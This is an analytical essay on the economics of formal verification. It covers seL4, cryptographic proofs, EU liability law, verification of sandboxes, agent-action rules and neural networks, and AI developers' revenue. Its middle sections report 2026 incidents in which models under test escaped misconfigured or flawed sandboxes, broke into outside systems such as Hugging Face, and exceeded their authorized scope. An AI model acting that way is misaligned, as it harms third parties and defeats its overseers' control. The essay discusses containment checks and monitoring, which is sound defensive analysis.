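Suppose 50 companies use the same library, and a proof of it would cost $1 million a year and save each company $100,000 a year. Together they would save $5 million, five times the cost. But a company that paid alone would lose $900,000 a year. If all 50 shared the cost equally, each would pay $20,000 and come out $80,000 ahead. A company that refused while the others went on paying would keep the whole $100,000, because nobody can stop it from downloading the verified code. If all 50 reason this way, nobody pays for the proof.

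A large enough user will pay for a proof alone. A company that would save $1.2 million a year gains even if it pays the whole cost and no one else contributes. AWS was in roughly this position when it paid Galois to verify cryptographic code that came mostly from OpenSSL.

If a proof cost less than $100,000 a year, any of the 50 companies would therefore gain by paying for it alone. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* warns that AI will only partly solve the problem, because no single organization will have a strong incentive to pay even if proofs get cheaper. That holds only while the price exceeds the largest user's own benefit. Even below that price, the companies might wait for one another, and somebody would still have to persuade the library's maintainers to accept the proof and keep it working, which can be harder than producing it.

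### Public and pooled money

Public money has the best record of the possible remedies, since it paid for most of the proofs in the table. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called HACMS, in which engineers refitted autonomous military vehicles with seL4. According to the seL4 Foundation, which promotes the kernel, the programme demonstrated that seL4 protects real systems in operation against cyberattacks. The NCSC, which helped to pay for the kernel's proofs, uses seL4 to keep parts of government systems separate, which used to require special hardware. It reports that this has saved money but gives no figure.

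Public funding can also stop. In 2021 CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, dropped the team behind seL4. *CSIRO boss explains why seL4 team was dumped* (Sadler) reports chief executive Larry Marshall's reasons: seL4 was mature and open-source, which made it hard to build an industry on, and the agency preferred to spend on AI. Free access to the kernel is a good reason for public funding, but Marshall treated it as a reason to end it. He also regretted an earlier deal in which Australia sold a kernel to the chip maker Qualcomm for a one-off fee and earned no royalties when it went into two billion mobile devices. *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline* (iTnews) reports that the University of New South Wales kept the team going with six months' funding.

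The seL4 Foundation, which started in 2020, collects fees from the kernel's users. One of its aims is to share the cost of what it calls "big-ticket" verification items.

Andronick's *seL4 Foundation Update* gives the annual fees proposed in 2025 as 2,500 Swiss francs for a company of up to 20 people, 20,000 for one with 500 to 4,999, and 100,000 for a premium member. Fees from ten companies in the 20,000-franc tier would pay for about one person-year of proof work. Members also had to join the Linux Foundation, which hosted the project, and this nearly doubled the cost for many of them. The seL4 Foundation has since become an independent Swiss association, partly to remove that requirement.

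Pooled money has kept work on seL4's proofs moving, but slowly, and large extensions still depend on governments. For example, the mixed-criticality version of seL4 lets programs of different importance share a processor without starving one another of time, which cars need. It adds about 15% more code, and its proof requires new invariants across the whole kernel. In 2022 Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 proofs, listed funding to start the proof about the C code but none to finish it. A donation from XCalibyte, a member of the seL4 Foundation, paid for the next stage, and the Foundation asked for more donations in *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation*. Proofcraft finished the correctness proof for RISC-V in 2026, and DARPA is paying to extend it to Arm.

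### Buying a verified component

A company can also buy from a provider that spreads the cost of a proof over all its customers. Using the earlier guesses, the proof of AWS's authorization engine costs about $2 a year per customer. Smaller providers can offer the same kind of benefit. MEP builds its air-traffic voice system on seL4, and a company called Neutrality is developing a cloud platform on it.

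Verified components spread fastest when they can directly replace unverified ones. HACL* and Fiat-Crypto replace single functions inside existing libraries, so a browser's users never notice the change. Even so, the style of HACL*'s generated code hindered its adoption in Firefox. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified implementation of the whole TLS encryption protocol, but developers would have had to rewrite programs written for OpenSSL to use it, and few adopted it.

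The buyer gets a proof that covers only the provider's component, under the provider's assumptions. McInerney counted 18 of seL4's 32 configurations as verified in 2024, so a device maker that picked one of the other 14 had a kernel without a complete proof. Release 17.0.0, in 2026, fixed problems in unverified configurations and in code that the proofs don't cover even in verified ones. The seL4 Foundation described several of the changes as relevant to security. Dodds and colleagues say their cryptographic proofs assume that other code calls the functions as expected.

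The proof doesn't cover the customer's own settings either. In 2019 an intruder used a misconfigured firewall at the bank Capital One to obtain credentials for its AWS account, and copied data on about 106 million people. The credentials had permission to read the files, so even an authorization engine that worked perfectly would have allowed the requests. Capital One paid an $80 million penalty and a $190 million settlement. Buying from a provider is probably the best choice for most companies, but they still have to check their own rules, for instance with a policy checker like the one AWS offers.

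### Certificates that accept proofs

Rail and aviation show that certification can make proofs worth paying for when the certifier accepts them in place of tests. Security certification has done less to reward proofs. Even at the top level of the Common Criteria, a manufacturer gets no extra credit for proving its code correct.

The higher levels have also lost official support. In 2008 a commercial kernel, INTEGRITY-178B, earned a certificate just above level 6 on fairly simple hardware. Heiser's *Formal Verification and seL4* (2023) reports that the US National Security Agency then tried to apply the result to ordinary desktop machines, concluded in 2010 that their complexity made this infeasible, and stopped certifying at level 5 and above. In 2019 ProvenCore, a small operating system from the company Prove & Run, reached level 7, which shows that a company can still get the certificate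 but not that buyers reward it. Heiser leads the seL4 research group and has reason to resent a scheme that gives his kernel no credit, but the dates don't depend on his opinion.

Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014), in *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels*, argued that certifiers should stop demanding tests that a proof makes redundant, and should let makers re-run the proof when they change a certified product. Suppose a device maker certifies four new versions a year at $300,000 each, and proofs replace half the work. The maker would save $600,000 a year, which could pay for a proof even if it never prevented a failure. If certifiers agreed, savings on certification could therefore matter more to device makers than liability.

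### Liability

Two European laws shift some of the loss to makers. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation of 2024, covers most products with software that can connect to a network or another device. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From 11 December 2027, they must also design products to meet security requirements and provide fixes, normally for at least five years. Breaking these rules can cost them up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

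The Act does not require a proof, and a maker with a proof must still meet its other duties. Most makers assess their own products and can include a proof in the file as evidence. Makers of firewalls and of hypervisors, which run several systems on one machine, need an outside assessment, and an assessor might count a proof in their favor. The duty to keep supplying fixes may encourage proofs more, because it makes each flaw that reaches customers more expensive. But the Act excludes medical devices, which have their own rules, so it would not have covered the pacemakers.

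Most of the Act doesn't apply to volunteers who don't sell their code, and the foundations that support such projects have lighter duties and face no fines. A company that builds a free library into its product must check the library, report any flaw it finds to the maintainers and share its fix. That gives companies a reason to care about the library, but each can still wait for another to pay for a proof. The Act also lets the European Commission set up voluntary security attestations for open-source software. If a proof could earn an attestation, and many companies would pay for one, the fees might fund proofs that donations haven't.

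The revised Product Liability Directive, also from 2024, covers compensation and treats software as a product. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. An injured person has to show a defect, damage and a causal link, but does not have to show that the maker was careless. Courts can presume a defect in some cases, such as when a maker withholds evidence. Free software that its developers supply outside any business is exempt, but a maker that builds it into a product is liable for its defects.

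Liability doesn't depend on carelessness, so a proof doesn't excuse a maker whose product turns out to be defective. The directive encourages proofs only by increasing what a maker saves when a failure is prevented. A device maker might pay the AI price of $200,000 a year for a proof that cuts the yearly probability of a serious failure by half a percentage point. If the failure would cost the maker $10 million and its users $60 million, the proof saves the maker an average of $50,000 a year. If the law moved half of the users' loss to the maker, the saving would be $200,000 and the maker would just break even. The directive probably moves less than that, because only individuals can claim, for injury, damaged property and lost personal data. Hospitals and companies would still bear losses such as downtime and lost sales.

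Neither law has been in force long enough to show results, and older cases are not encouraging. Bernardi and colleagues put the cost of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes at $20 billion, so manufacturers do sometimes bear enormous losses. But the system that failed was designed to rely on a single sensor, so proving that the code followed the design would not have exposed the flaw.

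## Parts of an AI system over which a proof's cost could be spread

An AI developer sells answers from a model, but it also runs much other software around it. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, run the programs they write in a sandbox, a closed-off computer that should keep those programs from affecting anything else. Another program decides which actions an agent may take. The developer also has to store the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Serving software passes customers' requests to the model and returns the answers, which the developer may check against written rules.

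A proof about the software around a model doesn't have to depend on the model. The programs that agents write are inputs to the sandbox, just as customers' policies are inputs to the authorization engine. A proof about the sandbox can therefore cover all of those programs, and it still holds when the developer replaces the model.

The next table describes a hypothetical large developer. The daily counts are assumptions, and the lifetimes are rough guesses.

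| Part | Uses a day | Same for every use? | Lifetime | What a specification can cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | 10 million programs | same code, different settings | years | which data and networks a program can reach |
| Rules on agents' actions | 100 million actions | same engine, different rules | years for the engine | which actions to allow |
| Keys and stored weights | 10,000 reads of the weights | yes | years | who may read the weights, and how to encrypt them |
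| Serving software | 1 billion requests | mostly, with variants for different chips | months between major changes | keeping customers' data apart |
| Output checks | 10 million answers | same solver, different rules | years for the solver | whether an answer breaks a written rule |
| Model | 1 billion requests | yes | weeks to a year or two | very little |

Although the model and the serving software carry the most traffic, they change fastest. The authorization engine's proof saved a lot of computing time, but the rules on agents' actions are applied far too rarely for a proof to do the same. At 100 million actions a day, saving one microsecond per action is worth about 40 cents a year. A proof of these rules has to pay for itself by preventing losses or by letting engineers release changes sooner.

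### Renting isolation

The software that isolates one sandbox's memory from another's is the same for every customer, so a cloud provider can spread the cost of proving it across its customers. AWS has done this with the Nitro Isolation Engine, the verified component of its virtualization layer. Saidi explains that the rest of that layer can reach customers' data only through the engine's small set of calls. According to The Mainstream's *AWS launches Graviton5 with 192 cores and formally verified VM isolation technology*, AWS counts more than 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof, compared with 200,000 for seL4.

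AWS hasn't said how much its proof cost. Suppose it cost $50 million and AWS spreads that over ten million processor cores and five years. That comes to $1 per core per year, compared with about $350 a year to rent a core at 4 cents an hour. A developer that wanted its own proof of this kind would have to pay the whole $50 million.

AI developers could become large customers for this. *AWS Graviton5 Reframes the CPU as Agentic AI Infrastructure*, by the analyst firm Futurum, reports that Meta has committed to tens of millions of cores of AWS's Graviton processors. The engine runs on Graviton5, and Meta's commitment may include older generations. Graviton5 is a general-purpose processor, while large models mostly run on graphics processors and similar chips. The engine is therefore better suited to protecting the machines where agents run their code than those that hold the model.

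### What failed when agents reached outside systems

Isolating a sandbox's memory doesn't control which networks it can use. Engineers choose those networks in the sandbox's settings, and some of those settings were wrong in 2026. In July of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing for hacking skills had broken into other organizations' systems.

Anthropic's case is the simpler one. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reports that it had told the models they had no internet access. A misconfiguration in a testing partner's environment had left the connection open, and neither company knew. The models found real systems and mostly treated them as part of the exercise. The rule that failed is easy to state:

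> For every address *d* outside the test network: the sandbox's network rules block *d*.

A solver can check this the way AWS's policy checker looks for outsiders who have access. It searches for an outside address that the rules let through, and if it finds one, engineers can fix the rules before any model runs. But a script that tried to contact an outside website before each test would very probably have caught this mistake too, because the machines had direct access. The solver is better at catching subtler mistakes, such as a rule that opens one small range of addresses.

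Reviewing records afterwards is a poor substitute for either check. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found unauthorized access in six. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. A check of the settings covers every run that uses them, so the amount of checking depends on the number of test environments, each of which brings new settings. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, Anthropic later found several more misconfigured sandboxes that models had exploited, but the models had not broken into any outside system. Anthropic's testing partners must now verify isolation before every evaluation.

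OpenAI's case doesn't fit this pattern. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company had tested and validated its sandbox. Agents inside could use a package service, a third-party program that OpenAI hosted on its own network to fetch software libraries from the internet. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in that service, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

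The rule about outside addresses could have held throughout, because the sandbox itself reached only an internal machine. A more useful rule would have covered whole routes:

> Every route from the sandbox to the internet passes at least two barriers, each of which blocks unauthorized traffic without the other's help.

Engineers can check this on a map of the network by counting each barrier as one and every other machine as zero, then using a standard shortest-path program to find the route with the fewest barriers. By OpenAI's account, the route through the package service seems to have had one barrier. OpenAI has since built controls intended to ensure that a single compromised service can't provide a route to the internet. But its agents had combined several flaws, so a second barrier would have made the escape harder but not impossible. The check also assumes that the map is accurate.

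The third case had no boundary to check, because the UK government's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Anthropic's model internet access for a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the model took unauthorized actions on the live internet during that test.

| Case | What failed | Would a proof of isolation code have helped? | Would a check of settings have helped? |
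|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three incidents | a connection that should have been closed | no | yes, and so would a simple connection test |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | unknown flaws in a service the sandbox could use | no | only if the rule required a second barrier |
| UK AI Security Institute | the model's conduct with access it had | no | no |

A check of settings would therefore have been more useful than a proof of isolation code. But wrong settings fully explain how the models got out only in Anthropic's own incidents, and they don't explain why the models behaved as they did once outside. Anthropic at first called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model's alignment. In a later assessment, it conceded that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe.

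Monitoring might have limited the damage more cheaply than any proof. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system, which reads the agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That system wasn't running on these tests.

### Rules on agents' actions

A developer can still control how an agent uses legitimate access. A program between the agent and its tools can allow or refuse each action, much as the authorization engine does for each request. In an interview with Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, Cook recommends specifying the limits within which agents may act, enforcing them with a system such as AWS's AgentCore, and then having engineers reason about what the agents' combined behaviour can lead to.

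Some rules depend on what has already happened. Cook's example is a rule that calls to two procedures must strictly alternate. Suppose that an agent needs one approval for each payment. The program keeps a number *b*, which starts at 0. It accepts an approval only when *b* is 0 and then sets *b* to 1. It allows a payment only when *b* is 1 and then sets *b* back to 0. The claim to prove is that

> approvals − payments = *b*, at every moment.

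Both sides start at zero. An approval raises both by one, a payment lowers both by one, and a refused action changes neither. Since *b* is never negative, payments never outnumber approvals. The proof makes no assumption about the agent, so it holds for any model, including a careless or hostile one or one not yet built.

Permissions that look harmless for each agent can still combine to break a rule. Cook gives the example of a bank whose agents must not share information between its consumer and investment businesses. If one agent may read consumer accounts and message a scheduling agent, which may message the investment desk, consumer information has a path to the investment desk. The route check that works for networks also works here, with agents treated as machines and permitted messages as connections.

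AWS's Cedar is an authorization engine with a verified model and tested production code. A proof about such an engine could last as long as the engine does, since new customers and new models change only its inputs. The engine can't judge the purpose of an action. It can limit the addresses to which an agent sends email, but it can't reliably tell whether a permitted email reveals a secret in paraphrase.

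### Keys, weights and serving software

Encryption is the easiest part of the system to verify, because a developer can use already verified code from HACL* or Fiat-Crypto without paying for a proof. Access to the weights needs only a short specification, because only a few programs should read them. A policy checker can look for any other program that the access rules would admit. The list of programs allowed to read the weights stays almost the same from one model to the next, even though the weights themselves change.

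Data can also leak from inside an authorized program. Cook says AWS's security team has introduced an analysis across Amazon that tracks data within whole services. It checks rules such as "all data at rest is encrypted" and "credentials are never logged". An AI developer could use the same kind of analysis to check that no program writes unencrypted weights to a disk or a log. OpenAI listed tighter control of access to weights among its changes after the Hugging Face incident, though it didn't mention proofs.

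The computer that runs the model has to decrypt the weights, which makes the serving software part of the problem. This software also handles many customers' requests at once and keeps partly processed text in memory. The most important rule for customers would be something like this:

> For every request *r* and every block of memory *m*: if *r* reads *m*, then *m* belongs to the customer who sent *r*.

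The rule is short, but the code that must obey it changes often as engineers adapt it to new models and chips. At seL4's rate of about a person-year for a deep change, four such changes a year would cost $1 million in proof repairs. A developer could reduce this cost by moving the record of who owns each block into a small component that all the other code has to use. Most changes to the serving software would then leave the proof intact. AWS designed its isolation engine this way.

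It is unclear whether Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Meta has proved any of its own sandboxes, weight storage or serving software correct. Google and Microsoft have helped to pay for verified cryptographic code, but that code is a general tool and doesn't show whether they have verified their own AI systems. Cook says most builders of large language models are now combining them with theorem provers, and names DeepSeek and Google DeepMind, but this helps people to produce proofs and doesn't mean the developers have verified their own infrastructure. The remedies in OpenAI's and Anthropic's incident reports include stricter isolation, more monitoring and better training, but not formal verification. This is only weak evidence that they don't use it.

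### Checking answers against written rules

AWS sells a service that checks a model's answers against a customer's own policies. It uses the cvc5 solver, as Amazon Science reports. Software first has to translate the policy and the answer into formulas. Suppose a shop allows refunds only within 30 days of purchase, and a chatbot tells a customer who bought something 40 days ago that she can have one. The formulas are

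> refund → days ≤ 30, days = 40, refund.

All three can't be true together, so the solver rejects the answer.

The translation may introduce errors even though the solver's step is exact. Cook calls translating rules into formal specifications one of the biggest challenges in this work. He also says groups of people struggle to agree on what their own rules mean, which he has seen at Amazon with AWS's policy language.

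Cook says the service can "verify accuracy by up to 99%". This is AWS's claim about its own product, and he doesn't say how the company measured accuracy or how often the service reaches 99%. Suppose it catches 99% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 1% of right ones. If a chatbot gives a million answers a day and 5% are wrong, 500 wrong answers get through and the service rejects 9,500 right ones. If only 0.5% are wrong, just 50 get through, but about two-thirds of the rejected answers are right. The service could still be very useful to a bank, but it doesn't offer the guarantee that the proof of the authorization engine does.

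The cost is still easy to spread because many customers share the solver, and each customer's rules stay valid when the developer replaces the model.

### A proof that lasts seven weeks

The model handles all requests with the same weights, so a proof's cost could be spread over all of them, but the model doesn't last long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organization that combines test results into an index of model capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year. After another model overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. By contrast, AWS's old authorization engine had run for about a decade before AWS decided to replace it, according to Chakarov and colleagues.

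The next table shows the up-front cost of a proof spread over different lifetimes, for both the $10 million in the earlier example and the $1 million that AI might reduce it to.

| Lifetime | Example | Yearly cost of a $10 million proof | Yearly cost of a $1 million proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | median time at the top | $74 million | $7.4 million |
| 3 months | OpenAI's o1, the second-longest leader | $40 million | $4 million |
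| 1 year | GPT-4 | $10 million | $1 million |
| 10 years | authorization engine | $1 million | $100,000 |

For the earlier provider, which would lose $1 billion from a failure, the proof was worth $5 million a year. At that value, even the cheaper proof loses money if it lasts seven weeks. If the proofs last a year, only the cheaper one is worth its cost.

Seven weeks underestimates a model's working life, because customers keep using models that no longer lead. A year may be closer. The developer also wouldn't have to maintain the proof, since a given set of weights never changes. But a proof takes time to produce, and customers would use the model without one in the meantime. If the proof took six months, most models would have lost the lead before it was finished.

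A developer could avoid most of this cost if a program could produce the proof automatically for each new set of weights. The developer would then pay for computing time on each model and spread the cost of the program over all its models.

### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

Neural network verifiers exist for small networks. A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a property, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set. Researchers most often study local robustness, which means that if a network labels a picture correctly, it gives the same label to every picture that differs from it by at most a small amount.

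*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example of how verifiers work. Two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each lie between −1 and 1. The network computes *y*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂, then *z* = *y*₁ + *y*₂. The simplest method tracks only the range of each number. Both *y*₁ and *y*₂ lie between −2 and 2, so this method gives a range of −4 to 4 for *z*. But *z* equals 2*x*₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. A verifier that used the simple method therefore couldn't prove that *z* stays below 3. Better methods express each number in terms of the original inputs and get the exact range here.

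Real networks also contain units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. If a verifier can't determine which case applies to a unit, it may have to check both separately. Fifty undetermined units give up to 2^50 combinations, or about 10^15, though good verifiers rule out many at once.

Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists networks with between about 100 and 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers). The properties to be proved vary with the network's use.

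| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting when an aircraft part will wear out | 60,000–262,000 | the prediction stays in an expected range, and moves the right way as readings change |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | the label stays the same when each colour value changes by up to 1/255 |
| Solving for power flows in a grid | 4,000–680,000 | the solution breaks the grid's physical limits by no more than a set tolerance |
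| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | small changes to one or more pixels don't change the label |

The networks on this list are ones that teams could try to verify, and some of the problems remain unsolved. The vision transformers are the most similar to language models, which are also transformers. The competition uses versions with only two or three layers because larger ones are so hard to verify, and these small versions label about 60% of pictures correctly. Each robustness proof covers a small region around one picture, so 100 proofs cover 100 such regions and leave the rest of the possible pictures unchecked.

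Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that memory is a major limit. They split the data for a very wide layer between two graphics processors, which cut the peak memory on each from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes, but on deeper networks the resulting ranges were too wide to be useful. A second method saved less memory but left the ranges unchanged, and they used it to complete a proof for an image classifier from the 2024 competition. The classifiers in the 2025 version of that benchmark have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. When the verifier has to split cases, most of the memory goes to its working data for each unit, so spreading the weights over more processors will not be enough to verify much larger networks.

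A language model with 100 billion parameters has more than 700 times as many as VGG-16 and over a million times as many as the competition's vision transformers.

### Proofs about language models

The set of possible inputs is a further obstacle. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives a general result for verifiers that can only prompt a model and read its answers. In the worst case, the number of prompts they must try is proportional to the number of possible prompts, because the model might misbehave on the ones they skipped. At a trillion prompts a second, trying all 10^47 would take about 3 × 10^27 years.

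A verifier that looks inside the model could in principle do better, but the paper argues that proofs are practical only when the prompts follow a regular pattern that a formula can describe. A model that reads only commands of the form "move item *N* to shelf *M*" might qualify, but a general chatbot doesn't. Training a model so that small input changes can cause only small output changes isn't a good alternative either, because it reduces accuracy and still gives only weak guarantees.

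Someone would also have to specify what the model should do. "Never give harmful advice" isn't a formal property until somebody defines harm for every possible answer. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, leave that definition to a judge, which can be a trained classifier or a person. They also fix one prompt and ask how likely a harmful answer is, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

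The ordinary approach is to sample answers. If none of *n* answers is harmful, the standard formula they use puts the probability, with 99% confidence, below

> 1 − 0.005^(1/*n*).

For 1,000 answers the upper limit is 0.53%, and for a million it is about 5 in a million. The lower limit stays at zero until a harmful answer appears.

Nazeri and colleagues found a way to raise the lower limit on the probability of harm. The model builds an answer one token at a time and assigns each possible next token a probability. Suppose an answer begins with three tokens whose probabilities are 0.1, 0.02 and 0.5, and the judge already considers this beginning harmful. The answer stays harmful whatever follows, so the probability of harm is at least 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.1%. Each further harmful beginning raises this limit. The researchers use patterns inside the model to guess where to search, and a bad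 guess wastes time but can't make the limit wrong.

With this lower limit, a developer can prove that a model is at least that dangerous. To show that a model is safe, the developer needs an upper limit, which still comes from sampling. Both limits apply to one prompt and one model, so the developer has to start again when either changes.

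## Whether a breach threatens an AI developer's revenue

An AI developer could formally verify some of the software around its models, such as the rules on who may read the weights, but could prove very little about the models themselves. Whether it has a commercial reason to do so depends partly on how much revenue it would lose after a breach. Sales figures are now available for the months after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins in July 2026.

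### Revenue and users

OpenAI's ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies about 1.2 billion weekly users.

Both companies often report annualized revenue, which usually means one month's revenue multiplied by 12. None of the figures below is audited.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
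|---|---|---|
| Revenue, April–June 2026 | $6.7 billion | $11.56 billion |
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | about $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth between the two quarters | 49% | 47% |
| Latest annualized revenue | about $50 billion (November) | over $65 billion (July) |

Anthropic's quarterly figures are the most reliable, because the company filed them with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). OpenAI's third-quarter figure comes from an unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its November figure comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), which gives no source. Anthropic's July figure comes from unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters.

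The companies also count revenue differently. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the sale as revenue and pays the cloud company about 16% of it. OpenAI leaves out sales through cloud partners. This difference led to a misleading figure in September, when Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put it at $50 billion. Reuters' source, in Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026), attributed the gap mainly to an attempt to make OpenAI's figure comparable with Anthropic's.

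### Sales after the incidents

Reports in August had put OpenAI's revenue at just over $40 billion, so the $70 billion figure seemed to show growth of about three-quarters in six weeks, soon after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. This briefly looked like strong evidence that a breach costs a developer nothing. *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*, from Asianet Newsable, relays a Financial Times report that the August figure was also an attempt to match Anthropic's method, so the two figures may be comparable with each other, but not with OpenAI's own accounts.

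Those accounts still show growth. At an annual pace of $50 billion, September's revenue was about $4.2 billion. That leaves $5.8 billion of the quarter's $10 billion for July and August together, an annual pace of $35 billion. September's revenue was therefore very roughly 40% above the July–August average.

Then growth seems to have stopped. EconoTimes reports the same $50 billion annual pace at the end of November, with quarterly performance nearly 20% below OpenAI's projections. If that shortfall applies to the annual pace, it is about $12 billion a year. Some of it could be a delayed effect of the incidents, but it could equally come from competition, OpenAI's price cuts or overly optimistic projections.

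Comparing the two companies gives weak evidence that breaches were not driving customers away. Anthropic's growth slowed from more than 140% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, when it disclosed its incidents. OpenAI's incident was at least as serious, so its growth should also have slowed if customers were leaving over breaches, but The Straits Times describes it as accelerating over the same period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slowdown to models that customers disliked, data-retention problems with its Fable model, a strong rival in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and possibly the season.

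Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that its existing customers as a group spend nine times what they spent a year earlier. Net retention can be this high even if many customers leave. Suppose ten customers each spent $1 million last year, three have since left, and the other seven now spend $12.9 million each. Total spending is about $90 million, so net retention is still about 900%. Gross retention, the measure that CrowdStrike reported after its outage, would be 70%.

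There are other reasons to expect little visible effect so soon. A customer who left OpenAI because its models had escaped would have found that Anthropic's had escaped too. Companies on yearly contracts may not reconsider them until 2027. Computing capacity is also short, as an analyst notes in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, so a developer that loses one customer may sell the capacity to another. Neither The Straits Times nor PYMNTS names a customer that cancelled a contract because of the incidents.

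As with Microsoft, a loss too small for outsiders to see could still be large enough to justify a proof. The example proof in the break-even calculation, at $2 million a year, paid for itself if the failure would cost its owner $400 million. That is 0.6% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter pace, and 1% of OpenAI's. Outsiders could not detect a change that small in companies growing by half in a quarter.

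How much an AI developer loses from a lost sale depends on whether demand exceeds its computing capacity. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. If demand fell below the capacity it had bought, each lost sale would cost it almost the full price, because it would still have to pay for the computing. While demand exceeds capacity, a lost sale costs it very little.

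### The costs that did appear

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company paused part of its training for two weeks in August. It later shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Proofs of isolation code would not have saved that release, because the problem was the model's behavior. OpenAI also lost less than a whole generation of sales, since it launched the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra in October.

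Anthropic told investors that it had delayed the first stage of training a new model for more than a month while it strengthened protections against theft of its weights and intellectual property, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). The rules on who may read the weights are short enough to specify and check.

If a month's delay costs 2% of one quarter's revenue, Anthropic would lose about $340 million, or $11 million a day. The example proof would then pay for itself by shortening one such delay a year by a few hours. The 2% is a guess. A proof also takes months, so Anthropic would need to have it before the delay began. Protection against theft also involves staff, buildings and hardware, which a proof of access rules doesn't cover. Even so, shortening delays may be a better commercial reason for a proof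 than keeping customers.

Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, reported that Anthropic also disclosed an open inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, September 2026) reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so the whole inquiry should not be attributed to the July incidents.

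The case for revenue at risk is in one respect better documented for Anthropic than for AWS, whose papers never give lost revenue as a reason for their proofs. According to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told investors that harmful use of its models could mean lost customers, lower revenue and financial liability. However, a company selling shares has good legal reasons to list every risk it can think of, and Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. The warning shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought the loss possible, but not how likely anyone at the company thought it was.

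Anthropic warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), its prospectus ties its success largely to keeping its models among the most advanced. A breach might drive away customers, but pausing training to prevent one could delay revenue and help its rivals.

### Insurance

An insurer could give developers that have a proof a regular saving by charging them lower premiums. So far, insurers have been wary of covering AI at all, and they were already wary months before the July 2026 incidents. In October 2025, Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* relayed a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits. The insurer Mosaic chose not to cover risks from large language models, according to Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's*. EconoFact reports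 that insurers lack reliable data on large AI losses.

Anthropic has since told investors that a catastrophe might exceed the capacity of "the insurance industry in the aggregate", as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports. Anthropic added that it might be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

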